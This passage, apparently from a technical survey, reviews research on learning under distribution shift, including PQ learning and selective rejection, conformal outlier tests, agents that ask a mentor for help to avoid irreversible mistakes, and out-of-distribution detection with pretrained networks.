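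Another bound is better when Q changes only the proportions. In the earlier example of two hospitals, suppose no kind of scan is more than three times as common at the new hospital as at the old one. A learner that rejects 1% of the old hospital's scans then rejects at most 3% of the new hospital's.

A system may also reject some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. A PQ learner might avoid those errors by refusing to serve dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting better data.

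### Computation and one-sided errors

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for simple classes when no classifier fits the data perfectly. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that an easier task, *reliable learning*, is enough. A reliable learner must almost entirely avoid one type of error while making as few of the other type as possible. For example, a spam filter must hardly ever delete genuine mail, but can let some spam through.

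Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier and then splits the inputs by whether the classifier labels them 0 or 1. Within each group, it trains reliable learners to pick out inputs that clearly come from Q, with almost no false alarms on P, and rejects those inputs.

A four-point example shows why the split is needed. Suppose each available classifier is a straight line through the origin of a plane. P produces the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and Q produces these and also (0, 1) and (0, −1). The labels of the first pair don't determine the labels of the second, so the learner has to reject the second pair. But a line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no such line can separate the two pairs. After the split, each part contains one familiar point and one new one, which a line can separate.

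Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner can perform reliable learning, so the two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Reliable learning appears harder than ordinary noise-free learning but easier than learning with arbitrary noise. It is believed to be intractable even for some very simple classes, such as rules that require several conditions to hold at once.

### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

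Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner a coarser choice. It either accepts the whole batch of new inputs and outputs a classifier, or refuses the batch. If it accepts, the classifier's error on Q must be at most ε (*soundness*). If P and Q are the same, the learner must accept (*completeness*). Both conditions must hold with high probability.

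They obtain efficient algorithms by assuming that P has a convenient known form, such as a Gaussian, while leaving Q unrestricted. The main method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates:

1. Estimate all moments of the new inputs up to some degree k, and refuse the batch if any differs noticeably from the corresponding moment of P.
2. Otherwise fit a polynomial of degree k to the labelled training data, and use its sign as the classifier.

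This works for classes in which every function lies between two polynomials whose average gap over P is small. The average gap depends only on moments, so if the moments of P and Q match, the gap is also small over Q, and low training error carries over to the new inputs.

For linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs and no label noise, a refinement of this method runs in time polynomial in the dimension d for any fixed ε. Other classes remain intractable. Learning a convex region from Gaussian data takes roughly 2^√d time without a shift, but certifying the result on new data takes time exponential in d.

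Completeness is a weak requirement because it lets the learner reject any batch that differs from P at all. Suppose P is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and 1% of the new inputs equal 20 while the rest come from P. The average of x² is then 4.99 instead of 1, so the moment test rejects the whole batch, including the 99% that come from P.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) remove the outliers instead. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than on P, and rejects the region where that square is largest. In the example, it could reject inputs beyond 5 in either direction, removing the 1% and fewer than one familiar input in a million. Repeating this step gave the first efficient PQ learners for several standard classes in high dimensions, again with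 Gaussian or similarly regular training inputs. It also gave batch learners that accept small shifts.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) also takes the learned classifier's outputs into account when searching for outliers, so it needs only a weaker condition on the polynomials. For rules made of s alternative lists of conditions on d random bits, the running time falls from about d^√s to about d^(log² s).

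*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing whole batches is no easier than rejecting single inputs if the training distribution P can be anything. A learner that refuses a batch has distinguished P from the new distribution Q, so it also contains a weak test for single inputs. The paper's method combines many such tests to divide the input space into regions, and rejects the regions that contain almost only new inputs. Known hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to batches, even for linear classifiers. The difficulty disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can request labels for training inputs of its choice before the new data arrive.

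Efficient guarantees for basic classes therefore need either such label requests or assumptions about P. The usual assumptions don't fit images well, because neither photographs nor the features that Sun and colleagues tested are Gaussian.

### Extension to neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the batch guarantee to functions that a neural network can compute, with numerical outputs and squared error. They assume the following:

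- The network's activation functions are *Lipschitz*, meaning that their slopes are bounded. Common choices such as ReLU and the sigmoid qualify.
- Training inputs are either bounded, with a further condition that keeps averages of polynomials stable, or have tails that shrink faster than exponentially.
- The labels of both training and test data are bounded, or at least have some bounded moment of degree higher than 2.

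The new inputs can be anything, but the condition on test labels can't be dropped entirely, because rare but enormous labels could make the error arbitrarily large.

With bounded training inputs, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. For general Lipschitz networks, the time can grow exponentially with 1/ε and with the width of the first hidden layer. The algorithm fits its own polynomial model and guarantees that this model does nearly as well as the best network in the class, up to unavoidable error terms. It doesn't provide a guarantee for a network that is already trained, such as a developer's existing image classifier.

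### Label noise, changed answers and late data

Most of the results so far assume that some function in C is right about every input. With noisy labels, the usual measure of difficulty is

$$\lambda = \min_{f\in C}\big(\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f) + \text{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big)$$

which is the lowest combined error of any single classifier on the old and new data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that a batch learner can't guarantee an error below a constant multiple of λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ generally can't be estimated without test labels. A developer can therefore have a valid certificate without knowing how much error it permits.

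The noise floor is higher in PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best classifier is wrong on up to 1% of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that both its error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P will be below √(0.01/8), or 3.5%. The best known upper bound, from the 2026 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, is

$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{train}} + \text{opt}}{r} + \epsilon$$

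where r is the permitted rejection rate on P, opt is the lowest possible training error, and λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ. If all three error terms are 1%, allowing 5% rejections gives an error bound of 41%, and allowing 20% rejections gives 11%. A little label noise can thus make the guarantee nearly useless unless the learner may reject many familiar inputs.

Earlier guarantees for the batch version allowed an error of λ + opt, which is three times the best achievable error even when the data has not shifted. Stavropoulos eliminates the extra opt by training the classifier for a stricter property, but the λ term remains.

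The correct answer for each input must also stay fixed. If a company rewrites its definition of spam, the learner will accept the batch, because the messages themselves haven't changed. The noisy-label theorem still holds, but only because λ has become large. The framework doesn't cover new classes, such as the fox, unless the developer changes the task to one with a correct answer for foxes, such as "dog or not?".

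Finally, the new data must arrive before the learner decides what to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking a day's images together, or re-examining lung scans after a new disease has spread. That delay may be acceptable for a content filter, but not for a self-driving car approaching an unfamiliar obstacle.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to systems that act step by step. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns to imitate an expert from full demonstrations in a training environment and from recordings in a new environment that show the situations the expert encountered but not the expert's actions. It considers the *policies* (rules for choosing actions) that reproduce the demonstrations, and picks one to follow and a small set of others as validators. The system acts until a validator would act differently, then stops.

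With high probability, the system rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it performs almost as well as the expert until it stops. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task, and 140 are enough for a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence. One example is a car that learned on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. But for the guarantee to cover that blizzard, the developers would need recordings of an expert driving in similar conditions.

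### Conformal tests for outliers

A more modest guarantee needs no labels, no fixed correct answer and no batch. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any detection score s for which higher means more familiar. They compute it for n familiar inputs X₁, …, X_n that played no part in training, and give a new input x the *conformal p-value*

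$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If only four of 999 familiar inputs score as low as x, the p-value of x is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. For a familiar input, the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t. A detector that flags inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the score is poor at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

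That rate is an average over the possible sets of held-back inputs, and a developer has only one set. With 100 held-back inputs and a nominal rate of 10%, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15% for about 1 in 18 developers. Bates and colleagues provide a correction that holds for any chosen share of developers, such as 90%, but it raises the p-values, which makes outliers harder to detect.

Testing many inputs against the same held-back set also makes their p-values dependent. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, then gives too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as held-back ones, using it to test whether a batch contains any outliers raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

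The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* remains valid. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged inputs that are familiar. This is useful when outliers are so rare that most alarms would otherwise be false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds simultaneous upper bounds on the share itself rather than its average.

None of this guarantees that the detector catches anything. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out that a rule that never flags an input meets every limit on false discoveries. In another of their examples, with 1,000 held-back inputs, 1,000 new inputs and a false discovery limit of 10%, the procedure flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values only if the k-th smallest is at most 0.1k/1,000. No p-value can be below 1/1,001, so k must be at least 10. If the new inputs include five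 outliers, even a score that separates them perfectly ensures only five p-values that small, and the procedure finds 3.1% of the outliers on average. With ten outliers, the same score lets it find them all.

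## The view that a system should ask for help when mistakes cannot be undone

PQ learning limits how often a system is wrong on new inputs. That is enough if each error does little harm or someone can correct it later, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

Most of learning theory does not account for mistakes that cannot be undone. In *online learning*, an agent chooses an action for each input as it arrives. The usual guarantee concerns *regret*, the gap between the agent's total payoff and that of the best policy in some class, and requires the average regret per step to approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million meets this standard, because its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The guarantee is worthless if any one of those mistakes could be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe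 in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. The theory of reinforcement learning, in which actions affect later situations, usually assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets.

### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a stricter standard. An adversary picks the correct function from a known class H and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or replies "I don't know" and then sees the correct answer. The run fails if any answer is wrong, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit.

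If H is finite and there is no noise, the learner can keep a list of every function in H that fits the answers so far. When all the listed functions agree on an input, the learner gives their answer. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", and the correct answer then eliminates at least one function. The learner therefore outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

One of their examples is a bar with ten regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. There are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner replies "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups of regulars could be at the bar.

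The limit can be useless for larger classes, even very simple ones. Suppose the safe region is an interval [0, a], where a is a whole number from 0 to 7, and the adversary asks about the point 7. Only one of the eight intervals contains it, but the learner can't rule that one out, so it has to reply "I don't know". The correct answer is "outside", which eliminates one interval. The adversary then asks about 6, 5 and so on down to 1, and gets seven "I don't know" replies in total. With a million possible endpoints, the adversary could get 999,999, and if a can be any real number, there is no limit.

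A learner that may guess does far better, because it can go with the majority of the remaining functions and eliminate at least half of them with each mistake. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) studied learners that may make a limited number of mistakes. Suppose there are a million functions and the learner may make one mistake. It goes with the majority if fewer than 1,000 functions disagree, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Each such reply eliminates at least 1,000 functions, so there can be at most 1,000 replies before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 functions, and the learner can eliminate at least one of these each time they disagree by replying "I don't know".

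In general, a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) "I don't know" replies. For a million functions, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on "I don't know" replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

(The first and last rows come from the simpler arguments above.) A system that is allowed one mistake can ask far fewer questions, but this doesn't help if that mistake is fatal.

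### Payoffs as chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow mistakes but try to ensure that each one carries little danger. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a *mentor*, who demonstrates what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming there has been none so far. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

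$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy, the rule that gives the mentor's action for each input.

Multiplying payoffs penalizes small risks much more than averaging them does. If every payoff is 0.999, the average is also 0.999, but the product, which is the chance of surviving, falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, because an agent could avoid all regret by always asking, but it would then be pointless.

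The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's demonstrations, and it needs some reason to think that they apply to other inputs. That reason is an assumption called *local generalisation*. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

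If the agent responds to input x by copying what the mentor did at x′, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent doesn't need the value of L.

### When asking for help is enough

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. For any algorithm that asks the mentor for help at a rate approaching zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

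To see why, suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The interval is split into 10,000 equal sections, and in each section a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The danger of the other action rises from zero at the section's edges to L/20,000 in the middle, which is as steep as local generalisation allows.

The agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 of them and will be wrong about half the time, which means around 450,000 wrong actions. If L is 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 questions could solve this problem, but the adversary can always use more sections, as long as their number grows more slowly than T.

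This example is difficult even though its inputs are harmless, because the mentor's policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. The positive theorem therefore assumes that the policy belongs to a known class Π that meets one of two conditions.

- Π has finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs one at a time can force on a learner that must always answer, even though some policy in Π is right every time.
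- Π has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are *σ-smooth*. This means that the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

Intervals [0, a] on the real line show the difference between the conditions. Their VC dimension is 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the range where a might lie and declare every guess wrong, because the range can always be halved again. Smoothness prevents this because the adversary can no longer concentrate its questions on an ever-narrower range.

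Under either condition, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm achieves both goals. It works roughly as follows:

1. Give a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates Π.
2. At random steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. At each step, pick a policy at random according to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
4. Among the stored inputs for which the mentor took that same action, find the nearest to the current one. If it is further away than a threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

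Only step 4 uses unfamiliarity, which it measures as the distance to the nearest neighbour, much as Sun and colleagues' detector does. But here unfamiliarity depends on the proposed action, so a stretch of road could be familiar enough for braking but too unfamiliar for overtaking.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance test limits the danger of each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one input coordinate, a million steps and L = 1, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a danger of at most 1 in 10,000. The total danger is about 1%, and the algorithm asks around 100,000 questions.

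### Actions with lasting effects

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and the agent's only aim is to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to environments where the agent's actions determine which situations come next and the agent also has to earn rewards.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the problem of irreversible mistakes with a choice between two actions, one leading to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other to Hell, where they are low forever. An agent without a mentor's help can't tell which is which and gets no second attempt. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success, because all its actions there are equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's rewards along its own path with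 the mentor's rewards along the mentor's path.

They prove that an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, with no resets and infinitely many possible states. The result needs almost no new algorithm. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, its guarantee covers every danger function that satisfies local generalisation. For the proof, they choose payoffs that capture how actions change the next state, so an agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense also reaches states about as good as the mentor's. If the agent's total danger is at most D, its reward over T steps falls short of the mentor's by at most (T+1)D.

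How often the agent asks for help depends heavily on n, the number of coordinates that describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which it asks shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. With one coordinate, the share is about 3% after a million steps. With twenty it is still 72%, and it would take 10^42 steps to reach 10%. The agent starts with no data, so it has to ask questions throughout the state space. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could help a lot. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

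### Bayesian agents that defer

An agent does not need a distance measure if it has a suitable prior over possible worlds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. It defers to a mentor if that worst-case reward is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

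Their safety theorem covers catastrophes that nobody has thought to define. Take any event E that has never happened, and imagine a world identical to the real one except that all rewards stop forever once E occurs. No observation can count against this world relative to the real one until E happens. If β is high enough, it stays among the worlds the agent considers, so the agent won't cause E itself. The probability that it ever does so for the first time is at most

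$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the real world, and c_E is the prior probability of the altered world divided by w(μ).

The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its chance of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. But the denominator could be as small as one in a million, in which case keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act alone at first would increase the probability the agent assigns to the real world, but wouldn't change c_E. The prior must also include the real world, and a set of possible worlds large enough to make that a safe assumption makes the calculations intractable.

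Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gets explicit bounds by assuming that there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts on it, but delegates to an advisor if any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action. The paper also assumes that the advisor never enters a *trap*, a state with permanently reduced rewards, and has some minimum probability of choosing an optimal action.

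This agent can outperform its advisor and approach optimal rewards, whereas Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues guarantee only the mentor's level of performance. It also rarely asks for help, and the bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold when it plans 10,000 times further ahead. But it has only finitely many states, so it could eventually ask about every one of them, which is impossible when no situation occurs twice.

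### Experiments on when to ask

In practice, agents have to use the imperfect scores from earlier sections to decide when to ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the tests, the coin was somewhere else, and the agent jumped over it. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the mentor.

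Asking for help improved results under every rule tested for when to ask. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it usually did so at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, and about as well as asking when an anomaly detector flagged the game's images or the agent's features.

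To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues then trained two policies for requesting help, using the test levels themselves. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that received the game's images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the original agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, since the agent could succeed during training without detecting it.

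In real deployments, a system can't train on the test levels. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this realistic version of the problem. It provides simulated experts in a range of environments, but the agent has no contact with the experts during training and has to decide when to hand over control under changed conditions.

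Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, used language models to help an agent cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes in it. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It estimated its uncertainty by running its network 100 times with random units switched off, and queried a language model for an action when the uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The agent had trained on 8×8 maps, and the table gives its average reward on new maps of that size and on 4×4 maps.

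| Helper's size (parameters) | Reward, 8×8 | Steps with a question, 8×8 | Reward, 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.79 | – | 0.00 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 3 billion | 0.71 | 15% | 0.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.77 | 4% | 0.07 |
| 32 billion | 0.79 | 43% | 0.95 |
| 72 billion | 0.79 | 29% | 0.95 |

On the smaller maps, the agent succeeded only with one of the two largest helpers. But it asked for help on every step there, whichever helper it had, so the result is little evidence of whether it can choose the right moments to ask. On the 8×8 maps, it asked the 32-billion-parameter model for help on 43% of steps and always got back the action it had already chosen.

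### The mentor and the distance

The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so they ensure safety only if the mentor is safe. If both have a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step, both will almost certainly fail within 10,000 steps, yet the agent will have almost no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications without a mentor who is nearly always safe.

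The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. If a remote operator takes five seconds to understand the scene, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. Stopping to wait is also an action, and it could be dangerous. The CoinRun agent's mentor answered instantly, but the agent often asked too late for the answer to help much. Companies whose vehicles call for remote help face both slow answers and late requests.

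Local generalisation is harder to check. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the distance between the two inputs would have to reflect that jump as well as the difference in size. The algorithm doesn't need to construct such a measure explicitly, but it needs correct distances to earlier inputs. They compare this need to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

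The requirement is less demanding than OOD detection in one way, because an input from a new source is harmless if the mentor's earlier actions remain safe there. But it fails if two situations have the same features and copying the mentor's action from one would be dangerous in the other, because the distance between them is then zero and no value of L satisfies the formula. If Trinh and colleagues are right about the features in CoinRun, an agent that measures distance in those features would have no reason to ask for help when the coin appeared, however low its threshold.

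## Whether large-scale pretraining solves near-OOD detection

A network trained only on its own task may learn nothing about what would reveal an unfamiliar input, as may have happened with the coin in CoinRun. An obvious remedy is *pretraining*, in which developers first train the network on a huge and varied collection of data. They then either *fine-tune* it, by training it further on the familiar classes, or keep it *frozen* and use its features as they are. A network that learned to tell foxes from cats during pretraining should give them different features, even if its final task involves only cats and dogs.

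### Early results with vision transformers

The optimistic case began with Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 0.85. They took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis distance as the score, the best one reached 0.962, and even plain MSP reached 0.921.

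Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves to see how hard it is for people, and got an AUROC of about 0.96. They don't claim this is the best a person could do. But they had an advantage over the network, because they were looking for images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and so knew what the outliers would be.

They also compared several pretrained networks. BiT is a convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of a transformer.

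| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| The same, with fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Vision transformer pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |

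The larger BiT classified slightly better than the vision transformer but detected outliers much less well, so features that are good for classification aren't always good for detection. Attention can't fully explain the transformer's advantage, since MLP-Mixer did nearly as well without it. Pretraining with labels also helped. Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning a transformer pretrained with labels early so that its accuracy would match that of one pretrained without them, and the model pretrained with labels still had a clearly higher AUROC.

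Fort and colleagues' second test used bacterial DNA. In real sequencing data, 60–80% of sequences can come from unknown classes. The familiar data were ten classes discovered before 2011, and the test outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. The network first learned to fill in hidden letters in unlabelled sequences, then to classify the ten familiar classes. Its AUROC was 0.775, up from 0.66 for the best score on an earlier convolutional network. They changed the architecture and also added pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

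### Showing or naming a few outliers

Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few examples of the outliers, a method called *few-shot outlier exposure*. A small classifier on top of the pretrained network has one output for each familiar class and one for each outlier class, and the score is the total probability of the familiar classes. With one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 outlier classes, AUROC was 0.987, and with ten images from each it was 0.995. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 0.887. On the bacteria, ten examples of each outlier class raised AUROC to about 0.86.

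Ten images are far fewer than ordinary outlier exposure needs. But these images came from the same ten classes as the test outliers, so the experiment measures how quickly a detector can learn to recognize kinds of outliers that have already been found. This ability is useful when developers retrain a system regularly and can add each outlier they catch.

For CLIP, which matches images with text, names alone were enough. If z_c is the similarity between an image and the name of class c, the score is

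$$p(\text{in}\,|\,x) = \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{in}} e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c \in \text{in}} e^{z_c} + \sum_{c \in \text{out}} e^{z_c}}$$

An image of a horse may match "cattle" or "camel" fairly well when CLIP is given only the CIFAR-100 names, but it will match "horse" better once that name is added. CLIP had an AUROC of 0.695 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 using only the familiar names. Adding the ten outlier names raised it to 0.947 (0.948 in the paper's introduction). For street numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.997. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) traces *zero-shot* OOD detection, which uses no familiar images, to this work.

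### Detection without outliers or labels

Later work reached similar scores without using outliers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, argued that pretraining by classification encourages shortcuts, because a network needs to learn only the patterns that separate its classes. They instead used *masked image modelling*, which trains a network to predict the hidden patches of an image. Their AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 0.983.

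The paper's results suggest that detection needs more than masked image modelling, which the subtitle calls "all you need". The method also trains the network to classify ImageNet-21k between the masked pretraining and the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Without this middle stage, AUROC fell to 0.837. The choice of score also mattered a great deal, since MSP on the same network reached only 0.811. Li, Chen and colleagues report beating outlier exposure with ten images per class when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, but outlier exposure with just one image per class was still slightly better than their method on CIFAR-100.

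Barkley and colleagues dropped fine-tuning and labels as well. They tested 59 pairings of a frozen network with a detection task, 51 in vision and eight in language, and fitted two detectors to unlabelled features from familiar data. One fits a single Gaussian to all the features and scores inputs by their Mahalanobis distance. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and applies the SCOPED typicality test. With the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, not far below the fine-tuned transformers.

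The CIFAR tests are nearly saturated, so Barkley and colleagues also used 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and two harder collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, as the OOD data. The last column gives the difference between the two detectors' average AUROCs.

| DINOv3 size | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
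| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.005 |

Both detectors, Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED, improved a lot as the network grew, and they ended up performing nearly equally well. The same happened with Qwen3 language models as they grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On CLINC150, where the OOD inputs are requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.903, and ReSCOPED's was never more than 0.006 lower. When the familiar data were film reviews and the OOD data came from other text datasets, the difference between the detectors shrank from 0.175 to 0.002.

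But a bigger network wasn't better on every task. On the film reviews, the much older BERT had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for the largest Qwen3 model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis AUROC for street numbers fell slightly, from 0.997 to 0.983, as DINOv3 grew.

Other work also shows that a better classifier is not always a better detector. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that newer versions of the models in torchvision, a widely used software library, classify more accurately but detect OOD inputs significantly less well. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that accuracy was a good guide to detection among CLIP models trained on the same source of data. At equal accuracy, though, models trained on WIT data were better detectors than models trained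 on LAION data.

### Whether the outliers were new to the network

Pretrained networks may do well on these tests because they recognise the kinds of object used as outliers. CIFAR-10 consists of aeroplanes, cars, ships, trucks and common animals. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, or on hundreds of millions of images from the web, has almost certainly seen many of each.

Li and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared 54 ImageNet classifiers. Their OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21k images outside the usual thousand ImageNet classes. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and their AUROC was much higher than that of other networks with nearly the same accuracy. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this problem information leakage and recommends testing on specialised data such as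 pathology slides and satellite images.

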